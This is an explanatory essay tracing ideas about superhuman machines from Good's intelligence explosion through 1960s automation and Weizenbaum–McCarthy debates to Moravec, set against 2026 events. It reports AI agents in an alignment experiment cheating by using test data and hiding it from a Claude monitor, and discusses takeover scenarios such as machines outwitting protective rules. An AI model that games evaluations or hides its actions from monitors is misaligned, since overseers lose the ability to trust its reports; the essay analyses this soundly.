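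Good's advice to build early depends on both his claim about survival and his proviso about control. Suppose the machine saves humanity if people can control it and destroys humanity if they cannot. Building it is then safer only if the chance of controlling it is higher than the chance of surviving without it. Read literally, Good's opening sentence means that humanity has no chance of surviving without the machine, so even a 1% chance of control would justify building it. If humanity instead has an 80% chance of surviving without it, the chance of control has to be above 80%.

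Building the machine "early" requires a separate argument. Suppose that building it now gives a 50% chance of control, that ten years of research would raise this to 90%, and that humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself in the meantime. Waiting then gives an 81% chance of both surviving the decade and controlling the machine, much better than the 50% from building now. These figures are invented, and different ones would favour building sooner. But humanity has now survived sixty years without the machine, through several nuclear crises, so its chances of doing so were evidently not zero.

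The proviso also seems circular, because if a machine is docile enough to explain honestly how to control it, people already have much of the control they want. An explanation from a machine that is not that docile would be worthless, and people might be unable to tell, because the machine is cleverer than they are. A machine that is fairly docile and only a little cleverer than people might still help them build better controls before anyone makes a more powerful one. But the early machines would have to give good advice, and people would need time to check it, and an intelligence explosion might leave them very little.

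### The arithmetic of an explosion

Whether better machines lead to an explosion depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and the total for any number of them is less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

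| Doublings | Ability compared with the start | Total time if each takes ¾ as long as the last | Total time if each takes 12 months | Total time if each takes 1¼ times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 21 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 16 times | 33 months | 48 months | 69 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 45 months | 10 years | 33 years |
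| 20 | about a million times | just under 48 months | 20 years | 343 years |

If each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, ability still grows without limit, but more and more slowly. People would have decades to react to growth that takes under four years in the fast case.

The ratio would be three quarters if, for example, machines did all the research, machines twice as able did it twice as fast, and each doubling needed one and a half times as much work as the last. Each doubling would then take 1.5 ÷ 2, or three quarters, of the time the last one took. Doublings get quicker as long as each needs less than twice the work of the one before. If each needs two and a half times the work, the ratio is 1¼ and growth slows. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise treats Good's explosion as a matter of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", and calls the economics an open problem.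 Good's argument establishes that machines could help design their successors, but it gives no reason to think the ratio is below one.

The calculation also assumes that ability is a single quantity that can double, which is doubtful for something as mixed as intelligence. It assumes too that the ratio never changes and that only research takes time. Suppose every doubling also needs three months to make chips and run experiments, and no amount of intelligence can shorten this. Ten doublings then take about 75 months instead of 45, and after that the pace settles at one doubling every three months or so. Progress is still extremely fast, but the 48-month limit no longer holds.

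Without such delays, the twentieth doubling would take about a day and a half, and ability would become infinite at 48 months. That is physically impossible, so growth must level off at some point. But Muehlhauser (2012) says an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Even if growth stopped after ten doublings, Good would still have been right about the part of his claim that affects people.

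### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend of nearly thirty years, gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings".

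Good gave up his claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. He also no longer expected people to keep such a machine under control, as his proviso required. But he did not retract the intelligence explosion, the premise that critics had found hardest to believe. His new fear makes most sense if he still believed in it, since it would be hard for machines to take over from people without surpassing them.

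His reason was political. If several countries are racing, each has an incentive to build the machine before it knows how to control it, a worry that has returned in the disputes since 2023. But competition does not explain why a machine built in a hurry would kill everyone. Good also needed a claim about how such machines behave, and the lines Barrat prints do not contain one. Gray says Good expected machines that, without being hostile, would rewrite their own programs, weaken or outwit any rules protecting people, and perhaps destroy us by accident without caring. This may well be what Good had in mind, but it goes beyond what he wrote. Gray's account also needs a reason why a machine that aims to serve people would change that aim.

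The reversal is less complete than Barrat's account suggests. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, before either of his optimistic papers, so by 1998 he had reassessed the odds of a danger he already recognized. He did change his mind about rivalry. In 1962 he expected American and Russian machines to end their countries' rivalry by joining together. By 1998 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and he thought rivalry would make control impossible.

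Good's note therefore doesn't refute the argument for an explosion or the claim that a controllable machine would be a great benefit. Good, then in his eighties, stated a suspicion in a few sentences and gave one reason for it, the race between countries. If countries found a way to stop racing, that reason would disappear, and whether the machine could be controlled would be as uncertain as it was in 1965.

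### Good's forecast and the results of 2026

Both of Good's dates were wrong. What he predicted for 1978 did not happen, and the twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that he had called "more probable than not" in 1965 (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was right about the method, since he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks. These systems do not meet his definition, which requires a machine to far surpass everybody at everything. But an intelligence explosion could start with less, because a machine would only have to be better than people at designing machines.

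In October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a faster way to solve two problems in theoretical computer science, which people had sought for decades. One, 3SUM, is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The other is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Nobody had lowered either exponent, and many theorists had adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses by using Claude's algorithm to lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

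Theorists had already shown that both problems could be turned into a question about triangles in networks. They mostly took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard too. Answering that question amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when you need only a few entries of the result. The new algorithm takes an old method for computing the whole result and skips the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

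The practical gain is tiny, because for a billion numbers the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. The theoretical gain is much larger, because the same algorithm speeds up a long list of related problems. Good's picture of scientists taking a back seat only partly fits, because the two authors simplified, strengthened and extended what Claude had found. Claude then checked the main results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The discovery is strong evidence that machines can do original intellectual work, which Samuel had denied. But a faster way to solve 3SUM does not by itself produce a better Claude, so the discovery is not yet an example of Good's loop.

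AI agents that do research on AI come closer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

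For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

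This work resembles Good's proviso in miniature, because machines are finding ways to make machines behave. In one early trial, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 to nearly the same alignment scores as the released version, though only on the ten failures. The experiment also shows why the proviso is hard to rely on. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs the agents cheated, for instance by using test data and hiding this from the monitor. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so the researchers relied partly on the model they were supervising. But the operating system kept the unseen test out of the agents' reach, and people had chosen what to measure. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a machine much cleverer than us is giving honest advice about how to control it.

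Choosing which research to do is a separate skill, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested it. AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions people would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. The test measures agreement with human researchers, so a machine with better judgement than ours might also score badly.

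Weak judgement did little harm in the alignment experiment because the agents could try 150 methods at half an hour each and keep whatever scored best. Judgement matters more in designing a much more capable AI system if each serious attempt takes months and a great deal of money. A researcher who can make only three attempts has to choose them well, and until machines can do that, people's judgement will limit how quickly one generation of machines can follow another.

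## 1964 to 1976: freedom from work, and the fear of handing judgement to computers

While Good was writing about a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, Americans were arguing about computers that companies had already bought. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, grouped their fears into three kinds for the business magazine *Fortune*. Computers might cause so much unemployment that the government would have to intervene massively. They might become so intelligent that most people would be left with a humiliating and inferior place in the world. Or they might make neat decisions so easily that people would stop making the important ones themselves, including moral ones.

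Burck thought that if computers became more intelligent than people, they would also have better judgement, so people would no longer need to fear leaving decisions to them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, later rejected this idea in a book, arguing that some decisions should stay with people even if computers could get them right.

### A right to an income

Wiener had given the gloomiest forecast about jobs in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Language Log's *AI panics* quotes. He wrote that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the same economic conditions. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He thought office workers whose jobs needed only low-level judgement would be as exposed as manual workers. He admitted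 he was no economist, but guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson and the leaders of Congress a memorandum that built a hopeful programme on a similar forecast. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

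The committee noted that most people get their share of what the economy produces by holding a job. Machines were producing more and more with less and less labour. People who lost their jobs to them could buy very little, so companies made less than they could, and more workers lost their jobs. A country could therefore be able to supply everybody and still have a large class of poor people. The committee concluded that government should provide every person and family with "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether they worked or not.

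"The Triple Revolution" rejected slowing the machines down to give industry time to adapt, and wanted planners to encourage them. But it also wanted government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation where that would reduce hardship, which is close to the slowdown it had rejected.

The committee promised freedom as capability. People would choose their occupation from many activities that nobody then paid for, and would have time to learn, teach and take part in politics. A right to an income also offers some protection from domination, since people don't have to please a welfare official to receive it. But the money would still come from the state, so the committee wanted democratic control of the planning agencies.

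In Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a reply published that November, the Crowleys dismissed the problem of control altogether. They wrote that a fully automated system of production "needs no ownership nor management at all" and asked, "Who owns the air?" (quoted in Fifth Estate's *Beyond Automation*). Air is a poor comparison because nobody has to direct it. If two towns want the same steel, somebody has to decide which of them gets it, or program the machines to decide.

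Richard Brautigan gave the hope of freedom from work its popular form in his 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines a meadow where people, animals and computers live in harmony and people are "free of our labors". Readers still disagree about whether he was being ironic. In the poem, no one owns the machines or gives them orders, and the machines watch over everyone.

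### Fortune's confidence, and Simon's

Burck dismissed the committee as an "offbeat" group. He predicted that the computer would go down in history as the invention that kept the American economy growing at its usual rate, not as the cause of mass unemployment.

The committee had some evidence. Output per hour had grown by an average of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical rate. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and was around 30% among Black teenagers. The committee thought the official count of 4 million unemployed missed at least another 4 million, mainly people who had given up looking for work. But its remedies for the transition were small by comparison. It proposed spending $2 billion a year or more on public works, and estimated that $2 billion would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs. Two members, Robert Theobald and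 James Boggs, objected in a footnote that such schemes belonged to the old economy of scarcity. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) wrote that machines would soon "do all the work" and were already being built so that they could practically repair themselves.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He still expected full employment because of comparative advantage, the principle that more gets produced when each worker does the task at which they are least bad compared with other workers or machines.

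Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or sort 1,000 letters in an hour, and a person can write 2 reports or sort 50 letters. The machine is faster at both, but it could sort 100 letters in the time it takes to write one report, while the person could sort only 25. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense to have the person write reports.

This shows that the person can find work, but not that the work will pay well. An hour of the person's time saves 12 minutes of the machine's. If machine time costs $50 an hour, no employer will pay the person more than $10 an hour. If machine time falls to $5, the limit falls to $1. These figures are invented, but this limit on wages is what Wiener meant by the economic conditions of slave labour. Simon could be right that everybody would have a job, and Wiener could be right about the wages. People would then need the income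 the committee proposed even with full employment. Falling prices would help, but rent would probably fall less than the price of reports.

The limit applies only to jobs that machines can do, and there were few of those in the 1960s. Computers mostly made people more productive at things computers could not do, which tends to raise wages. American unemployment averaged under 4% in every year from 1966 to 1969, so Burck was right about the near future. This does not prove the committee wrong, because the Vietnam War was creating jobs and the committee had said that military spending was hiding the problem. But the much larger unemployment that Wiener expected by 1970 did not come. Language Log's explanation is that he badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns and control robots.

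### The figures for 2026

By 2026, computers could do a good deal of white-collar work, so the old predictions deserve another look. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

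That is nothing like the 1930s. But the two organisations attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. This supports the committee's complaint about statistics, because unemployment figures do not count someone who never gets a first office job and takes other work or stops looking.

The productivity figures suggest much less upheaval. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. The committee had treated growth of 3.5% as a sign that machines were replacing people. That was probably a poor standard, because it implies that machines are replacing people more slowly in 2026 than in 1963, which is hard to believe. Output per hour rises and falls for many reasons, and companies may spend heavily on a new technology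 for years before they benefit much from it.

The fall in labour's share of income is the best evidence for the committee's warning that machines would "absorb an increasing proportion of resources". The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay can still rise when labour's share falls, however. If total income grows by 5% while the share slips from 50.5% to 49.6%, total pay grows by about 3%.

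These figures do not show how much of the change is due to AI. The report on white-collar jobs names AI only as a possible cause. Its figure of 1.5 million assumes that growth from before the pandemic would otherwise have continued, but interest rates and earlier over-hiring could also have interrupted that growth. AI is unlikely to have started the decline in white-collar employment, which began in April 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. The drop in labour's share may partly reflect profits from building data centres for AI, which do not come from replacing workers. The figures also do not rule out job losses from AI, because new jobs in one industry can hide losses in another. A better test would compare similar companies that did and did not adopt AI, before and after it became available to them.

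### A humiliating place

Simon's forecasts about what computers would be able to do were bolder than anything he said about jobs. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value. Burck reported that Simon still held to this with three years to go. Machines did prove capable of these things, but decades later than he predicted. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and the 3SUM algorithm of 2026 shows how long machines took to make important discoveries in mathematics.

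Burck's doubts have held up less well. He thought a programmer who wanted a computer to write like Shakespeare would first have to work out what makes Shakespeare good and then put it into rules, which might take more talent than Shakespeare had. He quoted verses written by a program, including the line "Moreover, on account of hunger, the room was hot." Samuel, whom Burck interviewed, also assumed that people must understand a kind of thinking before they can build it. Today's language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of good verse.

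It is less clear that being outdone by a machine takes away any freedom. A chess player who loses to a machine can still play chess. She does lose something if she earned her living by being better than machines, but that is the fear about jobs again. Burck's word "humiliating" is about how people see themselves.

Weizenbaum made this the centre of his objection to AI. Newell and Simon had argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his family at 13, feared that people who thought of themselves as machines would treat one another as objects. Benjamin Kuipers (1976) worked in MIT's AI laboratory and disliked the book's accusations, but in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* he agreed that this was a danger. He wrote that people seem to owe much less to a machine than to a person, so it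 would be bad to encourage the belief that man is "only a machine".

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg doubted that history supported the fear that a mechanical view of people causes tyranny. He wrote that the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, were sure that living beings had a special vital force, and claimed more than an equal share of it for their own people. He also thought that people who study the mechanism of life are too impressed by its complexity to engage in holy wars. This is a fair answer to the fear of tyranny, but it does not rule out milder harms, such as a hospital treating its patients as faults to repair.

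### Neat, clean decisions

Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck quotes, thought the danger of leaving decisions to computers came from their not thinking as people do. If machines really thought like men, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. But a computer works only on the problem somebody has set it, while a person acts from many motives at once, including some he has not noticed. This difference matters a great deal in military or moral decisions, where nobody can write down everything that counts, though not in technical calculations.

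David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had made a similar case in *Science*. In their example, a computer finds the best route for a new highway from the physical measurements, but everyone may forget that the route will also make a neighbourhood ugly. They argued that people like to escape responsibility, and that a machine makes this easier by giving a clear answer without hesitating. Like Wiener, they also feared that military systems would react before the officers nominally in charge had time to judge.

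Burck thought only a fool would ignore these warnings, but he called them one-sided. He pointed out that businesses owned most computers, and that any company letting a machine do its thinking would soon lose to smarter competitors. Competition is an adequate safeguard when a company bears the consequences of its own mistakes and its customers can leave. But a defendant whose court relies too much on a computer cannot take his case to a rival court, and the people on an army's list of targets have even less recourse.

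### ELIZA and the automated therapist

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. He chose a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while seeming to know almost nothing about the world.

*The Limits of Computation* explains that ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords from a list, some of which ranked above others. A rule attached to the keyword took the sentence apart and used the pieces in a reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program could reply with a question about how long they had been unhappy, and it would have done the same with any other word in place of "unhappy". "Everybody" outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind, so the program would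 reply with a question about whom they meant. When it had no better reply, it produced a phrase such as "please go on", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

Weizenbaum had not expected people to become attached to ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and certainly knew what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room (quoted in Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum's secretary*, 2024).

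Others saw a use for this. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had worked in a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* quotes a group of psychologists who hoped that, after further work, one computer could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. This is the optimistic case on a small scale, since a working program would give some help to people who got none.

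Weizenbaum accepted in his book that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks". They may sometimes reach the correct answer, he wrote, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which he thought only people can do. In 1972 he had made the more practical objection that if nobody is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has grounds to challenge it.

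Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set out the book's main argument in three steps. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into words. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathizing with them.

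Weizenbaum's argument applies however intelligent computers become. He saw no limit to their intelligence, but thought it would always be alien to ours in some matters, because a computer would not have grown up as a person among people. Lederberg found this the most persuasive part of the book. Kuipers agreed about the difference but drew another conclusion, that a computer would be the wrong tool for psychiatry or judging because psychiatrists and judges need to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with. That makes the choice a technical matter, and a better computer might change the answer.

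Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, had more doubts about the first step. He pointed out that we often want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. He also thought the danger depended on the user. In his view, a competent manager understands why a program gives a particular answer and is able and willing to overrule it, so programs should be able to show their reasoning. But he conceded that many programs were too complex for anybody to understand, and his remedy is not much use with those.

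Weizenbaum's own test for dangerous work had a similar weakness. He wanted researchers to refuse when an "inner voice" told them that something was wrong, and asked why they should have to explain such a refusal at all. Buchanan replied that we cannot know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not make us much safer. A refusal without explanation also leaves others unable to argue with it, which was Weizenbaum's own complaint about computers.

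### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named artificial intelligence, circulated drafts of a hostile review of the book. In an early version, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's attack on the scientific view of life, taken literally, would rule out medicine. He saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He accepted that a surgeon has to think of a patient as an object while cutting into him, but argued that the patient should never be led to think of himself as one. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily teach patients to see themselves as objects, and that it would spread an idea of what it is to be human that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

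Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that lobotomy was a counterexample, arguing that if the operation destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure anyone. He offered to debate Weizenbaum at MIT and proposed a list of questions, including whether it is immoral to try to write a program for psychiatric treatment, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". He thought work on a computer therapist was premature because nobody yet understood the mind well enough, and he was not defending any existing program.

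McCarthy's answer about lobotomy seems right for harm to patients. If therapy by computer made patients think of themselves as objects, researchers could ask them about it and count it as a side effect. The harm to culture is harder to test. Researchers running a trial compare treated and untreated people who live in the same society. If computer therapists slowly changed what everybody expected of a sympathetic listener, both groups would be affected, and the comparison would not show it. No result could settle whether the computer decides "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", since Weizenbaum said this even of correct decisions.

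McCarthy and Weizenbaum worried about losing different kinds of freedom, though neither sorted freedom into kinds. McCarthy feared interference. He thought campaigners were seeking the power to approve or forbid scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping them. In his view, a ban would also take some capability away from patients if a treatment worked and they could not have it. Weizenbaum thought people lose their freedom when they stop choosing and can no longer hold anyone to account. Science had promised people power, he wrote, but had brought them "servitude and impotence". His complaint about machines that no one can challenge is close to Pettit's complaint about masters, although the unchecked power would belong to the hospital or court that uses the machine.

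Ten years later, McCarthy still thought the danger was slight. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), he wrote that he had not heard of anyone trusting an AI program too much, and he expected any such mistake to be "rudely corrected".

### A trial of breast screening

Researchers have since tested a medical AI system much as McCarthy proposed. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*, titled *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other kind, software first scored each X-ray for risk. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the software's marks to help them. In both groups, radiologists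 decided which women to call back.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, it also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings fell by 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would be better evidence that the software finds the dangerous ones earlier.

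The trial is a success for McCarthy's method, and for Lederberg's view that people should trust a complex program only after experience has confirmed that it works. Weizenbaum might not have objected to the software, because finding a shadow on an X-ray takes skill but little sympathy, and a woman still hears bad news from a person. The harder question for him is who will be able to overrule the software in twenty years. Radiologists learn by reading X-rays, and if they read half as many, they may become worse at noticing when the software is wrong. To find out, a trial would have to follow the radiologists as well as the patients.

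### The strike on Minab

Weizenbaum had also objected to military research. He believed the Pentagon was paying for speech recognition research as a step towards "a fully automated battlefield". McCarthy replied that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, critics should blame the assumptions, not the use of logic.

A case from 2026 could support either of them. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its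 findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

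If the cause was an old record that still showed the school as a military site, Palantir could be right that its software did not fail, and officers with paper maps might have made the same mistake. McCarthy would say that the data were wrong. But ignored warnings and over-reliance are the kind of failure Johnson and Kobler described, and they can happen when software works exactly as designed but its users stop checking, so Palantir's denial does not address them.

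Saying that a human made the final decision does not settle much either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If one officer had approved them all, his approval would have meant almost nothing. If a hundred officers had shared the work around the clock, they could have spent more than two hours on each target. Staff may also have checked many of the targets before the war. The public figures do not show how many people checked the targets, how long they took or how often they refused approval.

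Researchers could test such a system on old cases where the truth is known, and count how often officers catch its mistakes when they are in a hurry. That would be a fair military version of McCarthy's test, but it would not give the people at risk the protections of a patient in a medical trial, who can refuse to take part, complain, and sue the hospital. McCarthy expected experience to correct anyone who trusted a program too much, but the people who died in Minab had not trusted the system with anything.

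## 1988 to 1998: Moravec, Minsky and Vinge on machines that surpass humans

While McCarthy was arguing with Weizenbaum, Hans Moravec, one of McCarthy's doctoral students at Stanford, was coming to doubt that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy held that they were, and that only some theoretical breakthroughs were missing, as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Moravec was trying to make a robot find its way by sight, and his computer needed hours to match the views from two eyes. He decided that the computer was about a million times too slow.

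By 1988 Moravec was at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and his book *Mind Children* went further than Good or the 1964 committee had. Moravec expected machines to replace people, and was pleased, ten years before Good came to fear it. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he foresees a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned that human culture depends on human bodies a little less each year, as more of it is stored in libraries and computers, and that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture can pass from machine to machine without us.

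Moravec also resented death because so much of what a person has learned is lost with it. Wilde and the committee had wanted machines to give people back their time, but Moravec and Marvin Minsky of MIT saw the body itself as the constraint. In their view, free time was of limited use when the brain learns slowly and then wears out.

### A pension from birth

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing, while people lived by providing services to one another. But robots would buy no services, so money would pile up with the owners of the robot companies, much as the 1964 committee had feared. The majority would then vote to tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age step by step "towards birth". Moravec liked the word "pension" because he thought this would be the retirement of "the original-model human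 race".

Moravec thought that by about 2050 people would live off a rich robot economy as hunter-gatherers live off plentiful land. Companies with no human staff would compete to invent things for human customers. Only people could vote, so they would set the taxes. They would also design the machines to want to obey the law. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build robots to enjoy it.

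Such a robot would not want to rebel, which answers part of Wiener's worry about the clever slave. But its masters might still not understand what it was doing, and Moravec expected the companies to find "creative interpretations of the laws". He wanted further rules that would make law-abiding companies suppress rogue ones. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for machines that had already broken the first, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought designing those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

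Moravec imagined that people on Earth could improve their health and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, such as by converting to a robot body, would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get the fare to space and "absolute freedom" there. Companies whose parent firms had failed would also be in space, and with no voters to supervise them, they would redesign themselves as they liked. Competition would be fierce, and Moravec thought that people who waited too long to leave Earth might routinely be eaten for their materials and useful thoughts.

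He told Platt that humanity would probably not last long once these machines wanted the planet, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec says that "tame" superintelligences could look after us for a while, but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones and people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

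### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's dates came from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec concluded that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

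The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons, but he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. By the counts in his 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to one trillion.

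Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured the fraction. A third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, and would have put the brain at about 10 trillion or 1,000 trillion instructions a second.

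| Forecast made | Instructions a second needed | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer | in about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The hardware forecasts were good. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion instructions a second, as Moravec had predicted twenty years before. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 money), can do roughly 100 trillion calculations a second. That is very close for a forecast made 27 years earlier, although the rest of the computer costs extra and a graphics card is fast only at doing many similar calculations at once.

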